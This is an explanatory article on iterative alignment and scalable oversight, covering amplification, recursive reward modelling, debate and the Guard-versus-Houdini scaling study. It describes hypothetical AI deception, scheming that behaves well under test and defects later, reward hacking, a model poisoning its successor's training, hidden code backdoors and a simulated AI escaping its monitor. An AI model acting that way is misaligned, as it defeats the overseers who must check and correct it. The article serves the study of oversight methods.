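# Controlled intelligence explosion and iterative alignment: can alignment research keep pace with AI capability?

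## What a controlled intelligence explosion is

An intelligence explosion is a series of AI systems in which each system designs a more capable successor and progress speeds up sharply. In a controlled intelligence explosion, the systems keep doing what people intend throughout. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to do what people intend. Iterative alignment, one proposal for achieving a controlled intelligence explosion, repeats that work for every new system with help from the previous one. Whether it can work depends largely on how fast people and their AI helpers get better at checking AI systems, compared with how fast the systems improve.

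### Good's argument and its condition

The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

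I. J. Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow is too strong. By his definition, the machine is a better designer than people are, but the next improvement may still be too hard for it to find. If improvements get harder to find faster than the designers get better, progress slows down.

He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, as long as it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Connolly, Althaus and Skipper include this condition when they quote the passage in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, but people often leave it out. The quotation site organism.earth, for example, ends the quote just before it.

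Good expected the machine itself to tell people how to control it. Its advice is trustworthy only if the machine is already docile, in which case people hardly need the advice. Otherwise, the advice is worth little and may do harm. Good did not explain how people would tell whether the machine was docile. Any plan in which AI systems help with their own alignment has to avoid this circularity.

Good had written earlier, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), that the outcome, Utopia or extermination, would depend on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. In that account, safety comes from the goals people give the machines at the start. By 1965 it also comes from what the machine later tells people, and both ideas have remained in use since.

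Good also saw that people might at some point stop understanding the machines. He expected a theory of the brain to explain part of the first ultraintelligent machine's behaviour, but ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He thought it more probable than not that this process would begin within the twentieth century, but it did not.

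*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) defines the explosion as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic are among those who wrote the paper. The modern argument requires only that AI systems become good at AI research and development, not that they outdo everyone at everything. Such systems enlarge the research workforce, the larger workforce builds better systems, and those enlarge the workforce again. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement.

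Chan and colleagues focus on software because a company can put an improved system to work on research almost at once, while making new chips requires factories that take years to build. They list several things that could slow this loop, including diminishing returns to research and a shortage of computing power for experiments. AI systems already write most of the code at the companies that build them, but Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains are not yet large enough to set off an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close.

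Many experts have dismissed the idea of an intelligence explosion. Thorstad (2024), a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, recalls a panel that reacted angrily to it. But even people who doubt that an explosion will happen have a reason to care about control. Once AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, somebody has to check each successor, and there is less time to do so if a new one arrives every two weeks rather than every two years.

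### Control from outside and control from within

Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) use "controlled intelligence explosion" as a technical term in their chapter *Intelligence explosion*. Both then worked at the Singularity Institute, a small research organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They weigh the evidence for three claims: that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, that if it arrives, there is a good chance an intelligence explosion will then produce vastly superhuman AI, and that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would bring enormous benefit. They end with advice on how to make a controlled explosion more likely.

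The most direct means of control they survey is to give the AI desirable goals, so that it uses its growing ability for what people want and has no reason to resist them. Good suggested this in 1959, but it is now recognized to be difficult, because nobody knows how to write down what people value precisely enough for a machine to pursue it. A variant is the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's "Nanny AI", a system somewhat more capable than people that would watch over the world and hold back anything more powerful until humanity has worked out how to proceed. A Nanny AI would need good goals too, although a shorter list might do.

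Other methods restrict what the AI can do without changing its goals. Its builders could isolate it physically and cut it off from outside sources of information. They could set tripwires, which are monitors that raise an alarm or shut the system down when it does something dangerous. Or they could build a system that only answers questions.

Muehlhauser and Salamon have little faith in external constraints such as confinement and tripwires, because these set human intelligence against superhuman intelligence and nobody should be confident that humans would win. A question-answering system also carries risks, since people act on its answers. Even a team that contained its AI might only delay the danger, because other teams would be close behind and some would be less careful. They recommend that safety research outpace capability research.

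Their objection to constraints assumes that the people who build them remain limited to human ability while the AI becomes more capable. Under that assumption, the pessimism seems right. In iterative alignment, however, the people checking the AI also benefit from each gain in AI ability, so each new system is checked by humans working with a system almost as capable.

It also offers a way to follow the advice about outpacing, since human researchers alone could hardly keep safety work ahead of capability work that AI had sped up many times over. Carlsmith (2025), in *AI for AI safety*, describes two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, access to better AI speeds up the development of still better AI. In the safety loop, safe access to better AI improves the means by which people stay safe, including their ability to restrain AI development when safety requires it. The plan is to keep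 using the safety loop either to outpace the capabilities loop or to hold it back. In a companion essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research*, he adds that working out how to build superintelligence safely may take a great deal of labour, and that people may have to do it quickly.

Some writers expect this to happen anyway. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, sets out a "default" plan in *IIIc. Superalignment*, a chapter of Situational Awareness. In this plan, ordinary experiments on current systems get people part of the way, and millions of automated AI researchers do the rest. He is optimistic, but he warns that going from recognisably human-level systems to far stronger ones could take less than a year, and that managing this would require extreme competence.

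### The sequence of generations

A generation is one system in the sequence, and generation N is the one that people already have and trust. The procedure runs as follows.

1. Generation N helps people to build generation N+1, which is somewhat more capable.
2. Humans and generation N study generation N+1. They examine its work, test how it behaves and, where they have the tools, look at what goes on inside it.
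3. They judge whether it does what people intend.
4. If the judgement is good, they deploy it. If the judgement is bad, they correct it or build it again and return to step 2.
5. Generation N+1 takes its predecessor's place beside the humans, and the procedure starts over with generation N+2.

The attraction is that no single step is very large. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues that each generation has to align only a slightly more capable successor, never one vastly smarter than itself.

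This resembles a mathematical proof by induction. The first generation is weak enough for people to judge unaided. If generation N is trustworthy, people can judge generation N+1 with its help. If both statements are true, the chain can continue for any number of generations. But the second statement has to hold at every step, and unlike a step in a proof, it depends on fallible judgements. People who believe that humanity will get only one try deny that it holds at the step after which a mistake can no longer be corrected. Chan and colleagues describe another way for the chain to fail. They write that using AI reliably for oversight is still an unsolved problem, and that a misaligned system that helps build its successor could "poison" the successor's development. A fault in generation N would then be present in both the system being judged and the AI helping to judge it.

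The overseer is whoever does the judging in steps 2 and 3. It can be a person, an AI system or both working together, and under iterative alignment it is usually both. Scalable oversight means methods that let an overseer judge work it could not judge unaided. Suppose a model produces ten thousand lines of code and a programmer has an afternoon to approve or reject them. She cannot read them all, but she has a chance of judging the code correctly if a second model points her to the forty lines most likely to contain a fault and she can then see for herself whether the fault is there.

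That second model could be a general assistant much like the one that wrote the code, or it could be narrow. *Research Superalignment Should Advance Now with Alternating Competence and Conformity Optimization* (2025) uses "narrow AI" in the common sense of systems that perform only one task or a few. A detector that only flags probable lies has no wider aims that a false report could serve, so nobody has to ask whether it is docile. Narrow tools might therefore avoid Good's circle. But a tool that can do only one thing may not improve when the models do. Somebody has to rebuild or retest it for each generation, and a detector that worked on generation N may fail on generation N+1 without any outward sign.

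Overseers worry about deception in particular. A system deceives its overseers when it causes them to hold false beliefs, by what it says or does, in a way that serves its objective. A model that merely repeats a falsehood from its training data is mistaken. But if training rewarded a model for reporting finished work, and it therefore claims to have run tests that it never ran, it is deceiving its overseers, even if it has no plan beyond the current task.

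Scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of a hidden objective, goes further. A scheming system might behave perfectly while its overseers study it so that they will deploy it, then act on its own objective afterwards. Ordinary faults tend to show up with more testing, but a scheming system would behave well under test just as a safe one would, so the judgement in step 3 needs some other kind of evidence. Much of the work on overseeing AI systems is a search for that evidence.

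### Two arms races and one question

Writers on AI use "arms race" for two contests. In one, an AI system gets better at producing work that is hard to judge, or at hiding what it is doing, while those who check it get better at judging its work and detecting what it hides. The other is between developers, companies or states that each want to be first to build the most capable system. A developer with no rivals could still lose the first contest to its own models.

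Iterative alignment depends on whether the ability to check AI systems grows at least as fast as the capability of those systems. Suppose, as a simplification, that a single number measures a system's capability. Let *c* be the capability of the next generation, and let *v* be the capability of the strongest system that the present overseer can judge reliably. Proceeding to the next generation is reasonable while *v* is at least as large as *c*. If *v* starts out ahead and grows by at least the same factor as *c* at each step, it stays ahead however many steps there are.

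If *v* grows more slowly than *c*, a head start only delays the point at which *c* overtakes it. Suppose the overseer can at first judge systems three times as capable as the current one, and that with each generation capability doubles while the ability to check grows by half. The ratio of *v* to *c* falls from 3 to 2.25, then to about 1.7, then to about 1.3, and at the fourth step to just below 1. By then three generations have passed a sound inspection, which gives people some reason to trust the procedure, but the next passes an inspection that no longer means much. The procedure itself doesn't reveal this change, because the overseer will write the same report whether there are no faults or it can't see them. Somebody therefore has to measure *v* separately, for instance by planting faults and counting how many the overseer finds.

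Growth here means growth per generation, not per year. A developer that finds its checking has fallen behind can hold back generation N+1, use generation N to develop better oversight methods for as long as that takes, and then resume. The race between developers matters here because a rival may deploy a less thoroughly checked system during any month of waiting.

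## Iterated amplification, a scheme in which the overseer grows with the model

Iterated amplification trains an AI system under an overseer made up of a person and several copies of the system, so the overseer improves as the system does. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, devised the scheme. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) set it out as an algorithm in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* and tried it on small problems.

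Stuart Armstrong made a similar proposal earlier, in *Chaining God* (2008). He proposed putting a chain of gradually lesser intelligences between a vastly superhuman AI and the people guiding it. People understand and trust the lowest system, which checks the one above it, and so on up. The top AI works out the consequences of a given moral system, and people say whether they would accept them, because people are bad at predicting such consequences but fairly good at judging them. The LessWrong encyclopedia entry *agi chaining* records Armstrong's own reservations that the approach is slow and conservative and that the chain would learn only from people's current values.

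### The algorithm

Christiano's scheme builds its chain through training. Call the person H and the model X. One round goes like this.

1. H receives a question that is too hard to answer outright and thinks of a smaller question that would help.
2. A copy of X answers the smaller question. H reads the answer and asks another, up to a fixed number.
3. H combines the sub-answers into an answer to the original question.
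4. Training adjusts X so that it gives the same answer directly, without the steps in between.
5. The improved X replaces the old copies, and the next round begins.

At the start X answers at random, so H gets no useful help and X learns only what H can answer alone. Once X can supply those easy answers, H uses them to build slightly harder ones, X learns those, and the range of questions X can answer widens. Beth Barnes, a researcher who has tested related schemes, explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a model that imitates a person using the first model is imitating a tree of people two levels deep, and that each repetition adds a level. If each question is split into ten sub-questions, a tree four levels deep contains 1,111 people. Nobody has to assemble such a team, because each round adds only one level to what X has already learned.

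Suppose the question is which of two designs for a city's transit system is better. H might ask about cost, usefulness and risks, and a later H, answering the cost question, might ask about construction and maintenance. When H combines the sub-answers, H has to decide how much money a shorter journey is worth, and X learns that judgment along with everything else. So nobody has to write down what people value, and having to do that was the obstacle to giving an AI good goals directly.

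For the scheme to work, the amplified overseer (H with the copies of X) must be stronger than X and still aligned in every round. The first requirement is fairly mild. Christiano and colleagues point out that X still has something to learn even if ten copies working together do only 10% better than one. The copies can also work one after another, and they don't have the internal politics of a human organization.

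The second requirement can fail in two ways. Aligned parts might combine into something that is not aligned, or X might learn to give the overseer's answers without acquiring its intentions. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) covers a version aimed at the latter problem, in which the amplified overseer supplies answers for X to copy and also inspects X at intervals during training.

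### What the 2018 experiment tested

Christiano and colleagues used five small computing problems. In one, the model is given a rule that sends each of up to 64 items to another item, and has to work out where a given item ends up after the rule is applied many times. To find where an item ends up after 40 steps, H asks which item it reaches after 20, then asks where that second item ends up after another 20. The other problems included finding the shortest path through a network and working out the value of a variable that depends on a long chain of other variables.

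A short hand-written program served as H. To call it less often, the researchers trained a second model to imitate how it split questions and combined answers. They compared amplification with ordinary supervised learning, in which a model trains directly on correct answers.

Amplification learned all five tasks, at worst somewhat more slowly than supervised learning, even though X saw correct answers to hard questions only when the process itself produced them. It needed about twice as much computation per question, but it consulted the program only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task, while supervised learning used tens of millions of correct answers. That difference would matter a great deal if H were a person paid by the hour rather than a program.

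The experiment gives good evidence that training can remain stable when the target changes as the model does, but hardly any evidence about alignment. The program split every question correctly, the tasks involved no value judgements, and nobody was checking whether the model had aims of its own. Christiano and colleagues say the results don't show whether people can break up interesting real-world tasks. The question of whether a system is safe to deploy is harder to divide than a 40-step problem, which splits evenly into two 20-step problems.

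### How errors compound

Even in these tidy conditions, accuracy fell slightly with each added level, because a correct answer at one level depends on several correct answers from the level below. When those answers are less reliable, accuracy can fall steeply.

Suppose one sub-answer in 100 is wrong, each question needs ten sub-answers, and any error spoils the result. The chance that all ten are right is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904, so about 10% of answers fail. Those answers become the sub-answers at the next level, where the chance of success is 0.904¹⁰, or about 0.37, so about 63% fail. At a third level, only about one answer in 23,000 is correct.

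To stop this, something has to bring the failure rate back from about 10% to 1% before the next level begins. That means catching and repairing roughly 90% of faulty answers at every level. The share that must be repaired rises with the number of sub-answers a question needs, reaching about 98% with a hundred.

One remedy is to put each sub-question to three copies of X and take the majority answer. If the copies make mistakes independently, the majority is wrong only about three times in 10,000. A question that needs ten sub-answers then fails about 0.3% of the time, which is below the 1% error rate of a single copy, so errors shrink from level to level. But copies of one model will tend to make the same mistakes. If all three share even one error in five, about 2% of answers fail, which is twice the rate at the level below, and errors grow again. Voting reduces errors here only if the copies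 share fewer than about one error in ten.

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, call it an important open question whether errors accumulate in this way or whether training can dampen them. They suggest using groups of different agents and training some to look for mistakes. They argue that if the errors stay bounded, the reasoning by induction can hold for a whole series of agents.

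The example is harsh in one respect, since many real conclusions survive a few mistakes in the evidence for them.

### Recursive reward modelling and debate

Leike and colleagues proposed a scheme called recursive reward modelling. In ordinary reward modelling, people judge what an agent does, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and its predictions serve as the agent's reward in training. This fails when people can't judge the work. In the recursive version, people judge the work with help from an agent they have already trained on an easier task.

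One example is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take a person too long, so helper agents summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop, and the person uses their reports to judge the novel. This relies on evaluation being easier than production, which is plausible for novels and many other tasks. It also relies on the helpers covering everything that matters. If none of them checks for plagiarism, the writing agent may learn to copy.

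Leike and colleagues regard the scheme as a form of iterated amplification with rewards in place of imitation. An imitator aims only to match its overseer, while an agent that pursues reward may outdo the overseer but may also learn to exploit the overseer's mistakes. Such exploitation is called reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure of a task without doing the task as intended. In their Atari example, an agent trained against a fixed reward model earned higher and higher predicted scores while its real score collapsed.

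Debate strengthens the judge by setting two AI systems against each other. In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), both systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Asked where to go on holiday, one system says Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle this last point. She doesn't have to think of the passport herself, because one of the debaters has a reason to bring it up.

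All this depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as something to test. They also offer an analogy from the theory of computation. A judge who can do only quick calculations can check proposed solutions to hard puzzles in the class of problems called NP. The same judge could settle any problem in the class PSPACE by watching a debate between perfect players. PSPACE is believed to be much larger than NP and includes finding the best move in a game of Go with a limit on turns. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

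The one experiment in "AI safety via debate" used a program as the judge, which had to recognise a handwritten digit from a few pixels. Two agents competing to convince the judge chose which pixels it saw. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. That is a large gain for a weak judge, but the agents could reveal only real pixels, whereas agents debating in words can make false claims.

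### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, tested debate with people as both debaters and judges, mainly on physics questions. They fixed several problems, such as evasive answers and ambiguous wording, but found one they could not fix. A dishonest debater can often build a long argument that both sides know is wrong, even though neither can find the faulty step.

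Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number. A quick test shows that it is composite, but nobody knows its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some value and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't tell which without information about the factors. If the honest debater picks one at random, the dishonest debater splits that range in two and claims that neither half contains a prime factor. Almost every step the judge might check is true.

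An AI cannot always write out its whole argument in steps that a person can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI can reach an answer by a short computation whose human-readable version is too long for it to produce. Amplification and debate are both meant to avoid writing out that version, but Barnes and Christiano think the problem may limit both. They conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough for them to find a single flaw, or robust enough to stay correct unless it has many flaws. They believe that many important decisions lack such an argument.

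Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) change the rules in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, only has to say how probable each subclaim is. The prover then picks a probability to dispute and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches something a person can judge. The prover earns a reward only if it named the right direction, and the reward is proportional to the estimator's error.

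Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither system can tell which. The estimator gives each a one in ten chance of being false. Whichever one the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only a tenth. If the prover hides the flaw again at the next level, the error falls to about a hundredth. The prover gains almost nothing, and its false argument fails even though no one has found the flaw.

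Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator in this game can, on average, hold off any dishonest prover using not much more computing power than the prover has, as long as each step contains only a few subclaims. They also prove that an honest prover can win if it knows the answers to its subclaims and its argument is stable.

An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing, however the errors coincide. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If each has a one-in-four chance of being wrong, the errors can coincide so that the conclusion is certain to change, which makes ρ 4. An argument that needs all ten of its sub-answers to be right has a ρ of 10, because each error might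 occur on a different occasion and change the conclusion each time.

The method saves work over writing out the full argument only when ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims. The all-or-nothing question in the example of compounding errors doesn't meet this condition, so this kind of debate helps least with arguments in which errors compound fastest. If a true claim has only unstable arguments to support it, the prover loses, and people reject good work instead of accepting bad work, which is the safer error. Developers can also detect this failure because the prover's average reward falls below a known level.

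These results are theorems about idealised players. An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem, which three of the paper's authors later found and fixed. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) add in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that neither debate nor recursive reward modelling has a good way to combine pieces of evidence whose errors are correlated.

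### Yudkowsky's objections and Christiano's replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that the amplified overseer stays aligned. *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (Yudkowsky, 2018) includes Christiano's replies between his objections.

Yudkowsky starts from the point that a system built from aligned parts need not be aligned. He considers a relay of people who know only arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and each work for only one day. He thinks they could invent Hessian-free optimisation, an advanced technique for training neural networks that has no everyday analogy, only by following instructions they didn't understand, as a clerk might carry out a computer program by hand. Their good intentions would then not affect the result, because none of them could tell whether it was serving good or evil.

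Christiano agreed that aligned parts are not enough to make the whole system aligned. He argued that misalignment comes from particular optimisation pressures inside a system, so he wants to begin with weak agents that are free of harmful optimisation, combine them without adding any, and repeat. He traced his disagreement with Yudkowsky to how far intellectual work can be divided, and proposed settling it by experiment. The debates he later ran with Barnes somewhat support Yudkowsky's side. Experts were often right to be confident in answers for which they could not, in a reasonable time, write out an argument that a layperson could check.

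Yudkowsky also objected that amplification has no outside standard. If a Go program improves when it thinks for longer, but only up to a point, new programs trained to imitate its longer thinking will stall at the same point, and nothing in the process will show that they have stopped improving. Christiano accepted that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He expects people to reach good enough answers that way, even if each person has only a short time.

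They came closest to agreement on imitation. Yudkowsky liked the idea that an exact copy of a good person would be as good as that person. Ordinary training gives no such assurance, because it tests only whether a program does its task. A program that solves Rubik's Cubes can pass every test while also using the computer's memory to send out phone signals. But imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them, just as a person far cleverer than a pocket calculator still needs pencil and paper to imitate one. An AI that could imitate a person exactly would already be dangerously capable, so its makers would have to align it first, which is Good's circle again.

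Christiano agreed that he could not rely on perfect imitation. He and Yudkowsky had earlier discussed training a million different predictors and discarding the dishonest ones, which Yudkowsky estimated would make the system take a million times as much computation to run. Christiano replied that there were ways to reduce this, but that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom the approach. He added that he had grown pessimistic about the method anyway.

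Christiano put his hopes in two other lines of work. The first is informed oversight, in which an overseer with access to a model's internal workings detects when the model has chosen an action for a hidden purpose. The second is developing techniques for finding situations in which a model would behave very badly, or for showing that there are none. Both need an overseer smarter than the model, which amplification is supposed to supply. Christiano thought both problems were hard but saw no reason yet to be very pessimistic about either. He said that if either were proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that he was doomed.

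## How oversight fares as the gap in ability widens

Amplification and debate both rely on a weaker overseer being able to check a stronger system. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much weaker the overseer can be. They had language models play games in which one model, called the Houdini, tries to get away with something and the overseer, called the Guard, tries to stop it.

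### Ratings for overseeing and for evading

They scored the games with Elo ratings, a system devised for chess in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. For a Guard rated G and a Houdini rated H, the formula is:

P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

With equal ratings, the Guard wins half the time. A Guard 200 points behind wins 24% of games, and one 400 points behind wins about 9%.

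Each model has three ratings. Its general rating comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' replies. The other two come from the game and measure the model's skill as a Guard and as a Houdini. Engels and colleagues plotted skill at each role against general ability. They expected the line to be flat while models are too weak to play, then rise, then flatten again once there is nothing left to learn, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw. A simple counting game gave roughly this shape.

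The slopes of these lines affect whether oversight can keep pace. An overseer that stays the same distance behind in general ability has better odds with each generation if the Guard's line is steeper, and worse odds if the Houdini's is. This is because a steeper Guard line means that each gain in general ability adds more to overseeing than to evading.

### The four games

In Mafia, five villagers (the Guards) try to find the one player who is secretly the Mafia and kills a villager each night. In Debate, two Houdinis argue for opposite answers and the Guard picks one. This set-up comes from *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), which used weaker language models as stand-ins for human judges.

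In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a fault in a working program. It succeeds if the program still passes its normal tests but gives a wrong answer on an input the Houdini chooses, and the Guard doesn't notice. In Wargames, the Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, and the Guard plays the company's monitor. Each submits five actions a month for five months, and a third model narrates the results and decides whether the AI escaped.

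| Game | Guard's skill as general ability rises | Houdini's skill as general ability rises | Guard's estimated success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

All four success rates are extrapolations. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, a blog post about an earlier version of the paper, lists the models, which range from Llama 3.2 3B, rated 1103, to a version of GPT-4o, rated 1377, so no two are more than 274 points apart.

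The slopes explain only part of the difference between the games. The lines for Debate and Wargames have similar shapes, yet the Guard does five times as well in Debate. Much of this gap comes from the rules. A judge choosing between two answers is right half the time by guessing, so the Guard's 51.7% in Debate is barely better than chance. In Wargames, the Guard can't stop an AI from escaping half the time just by guessing.

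The Mafia estimate is also odd. The game opens with a killing, so five players are left at the first vote. If the villagers chose a player at random and all voted for that player, they would have a one in five chance of catching the Mafia and, if they missed, a one in three chance at the second vote. Their overall chance would be about 47%, roughly three and a half times the estimate. Either a much stronger Mafia player can talk weak villagers into voting worse than chance, or the fitted line doesn't hold for a gap that large.

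In Backdoor Code, stronger Houdinis produced working faults more often, but those faults were no more likely to get past the Guard than working faults from weaker models. The stronger models' advantage should stop growing once nearly every attempt works, so a line that keeps rising probably understates the Guard's chances at a 400-point gap. The scoring also doesn't penalize false alarms, so a Guard that called every program suspicious would never lose.

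Even with these corrections, the rates fall far short of the standards for other dangerous technologies. Engels and colleagues cite the American limit for nuclear reactors, which is less than one case of core damage per 10,000 years of operation. Failures per year and failures per game are different measures, but for scale, a Guard would need a rating 1,600 points above the Houdini's to lose only one game in 10,000.

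### When extra steps help

Engels and colleagues use the term "nested oversight" for a chain of generations of AI models in which each generation checks the next, so that no single check has to span a large gap in ability. They count the chain as successful only if every step succeeds, so they multiply the success rates of the steps to get the success rate of the chain.

Suppose a check across the whole gap succeeds with probability L, and a check across half of it succeeds with probability s. Two half-gap checks both succeed with probability s², so splitting the gap helps only if s² is greater than L. If one check across 400 points succeeded 13.5% of the time, as in Mafia, each half-gap check would have to succeed more than 36.7% of the time. For the Debate rate of 51.7%, each would have to succeed more than about 72% of the time. The rates in the table already assume the best number of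 steps, so splitting the gap further would not improve them on the fitted lines.

Whether the half-steps are reliable enough depends mainly on which side has the advantage when both are equally able. Suppose each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. If neither side has an advantage, one check across a 400-point gap succeeds 9.1% of the time. Two checks across 200 points each succeed 24% of the time individually but only 5.8% of the time together, so splitting the gap lowers the chance of success. Engels and colleagues prove that one step is always best when neither side has an advantage and general ability adds equally to skill in both roles.

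In one of the paper's examples, the Guard would have a 200-point advantage over a Houdini of the same general ability, and the gap in ability is 500 points. The success rates are as follows.

| Number of steps | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| 2 | 42.9% | 18.4% |
| 3 | 54.8% | 16.4% |
| 4 | 60.6% | 13.5% |

Two steps are best, but the improvement is small. More steps make each check easier, but not by enough to make up for the extra chances to fail.

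The exact condition follows from the Elo formula. Let g be the gap and a the Guard's advantage at equal ability, and write R for 10^(g/800) and A for 10^(a/400). A single check succeeds with probability 1/(1 + R²/A), and a half-step with probability 1/(1 + R/A). Two steps are therefore better than one when (1 + R/A)² is less than 1 + R²/A, which simplifies to:

R × (A − 1) > 2A

If the Guard has no advantage, A is 1 and splitting the gap can't help. With an advantage of 200 points, splitting helps once the gap is larger than about 373 points. However large the advantage, splitting helps only if R is more than 2, which requires a gap of more than about 241 points.

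Engels and colleagues find that when a Guard has a very large advantage, the best number of steps is about one for every 174 points of the gap, or nine for a gap of 1,500. So a chain of small steps can only extend an advantage the overseer already has.

In the earlier version of the paper, the best number of steps grew with the gap in every game except Backdoor Code. In that game, two steps were best for a middle range of gaps, but a single step was best again for larger gaps because the strongest Houdinis had overtaken Guards of equal ability. In Debate, the best number of steps can grow only if the debaters' fitted line slopes upward at least slightly. If the line is flat, the weakest debater is as hard to judge as the strongest, so the first of several checks is no easier than a single check. According to the blog post, the chance of success falls almost to zero at gaps of around 1,000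 points.

### What the arithmetic assumes

Multiplying success rates assumes that the steps fail independently. If failures tend to coincide, the chain succeeds more often than the product suggests. In the two-step example, independent checks give a success rate of 18.4%, but checks that always succeed or fail together would give 42.9%. Shared mistakes were a problem for majority voting in amplification, where several copies check the same answer, but in a chain one failure is enough to ruin the result, so a second does no further harm.

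The model's definition of success is harder to defend. A Guard wins by catching a hostile Houdini, and the calculation then assumes that an AI as strong as that Houdini can serve as the next trusted Guard. But catching an AI in a lie doesn't make it honest, so someone still has to retrain it and establish that the retraining worked. The games don't measure either step.

The model also leaves out repair, though in practice developers can correct a system that fails its check and test it again. A missed fault is more serious because nobody knows to repair it, though a fault in an early, weak generation might do little harm before a later check finds it. Developers could also check every system twice. If the two checks miss faults independently, a pair that each succeed 42.9% of the time catches 67% of faults, and the two-step chain then succeeds 45% of the time instead of 18.4%, a much bigger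 gain than splitting the gap gave. The second check adds nothing if it misses the same faults as the first.

A single number can't fully capture general ability. Arena ratings partly measure how much people like a model's style, as Engels and colleagues acknowledge. Even within Debate, the results depend on the questions. Stronger models were better judges on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, but hardly better on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. A developer therefore can't use a model's general rating to work out how strong a system that model can oversee.

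The games are also much simpler than real oversight. The hidden faults were often obvious to a person, and planning an escape in a story is easier than carrying one out. The narrator in Wargames also tended to repeat itself, using the same invented scientist, Dr. Anya Sharma, as the person the AI was trying to manipulate in 12% of the games.

There is little real practice to compare the games with. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods of this kind in production. In the games, the Guard always does its job, but real overseers may not check their systems at all. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) separates the capacity for oversight from the oversight actually achieved, because a company that could check its systems may skip the work to save money or through negligence.

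### Tests with newer models

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used much stronger models to study a related question, how much a strong helper improves a weak judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, they had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects, such as mirror life. The human judges weren't experts, and about half started with a false general belief about the subject. Reading a debate raised these judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy didn't improve when a single copy argued for one answer.

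That is a real gain, though the judges started below chance and ended not far above it. Combining several people's votes, weighted by each person's confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting them discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy.

AI judges did less well. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be chance, and the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues estimate that the gap between debater and judge was widest for people and for the small open models. Of these two groups, only people improved, so the width of the gap alone doesn't explain the results.

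Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer a more specific explanation in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In their tests, a strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a second copy of that model criticised the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They scored each judge on how well it recognised both right and wrong solutions, so a judge that approved everything would score badly.

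The critic helped the judge in three of five pairings. Compared with hearing only the proposer's defence, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 15.7 points higher when judging Opus 4.6, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 14 points higher when judging Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the third pairing, between two Qwen models, the judge gained 14 points with one set of instructions and 7.3 with a simpler set. In all three, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's. The other two pairings showed no gain.

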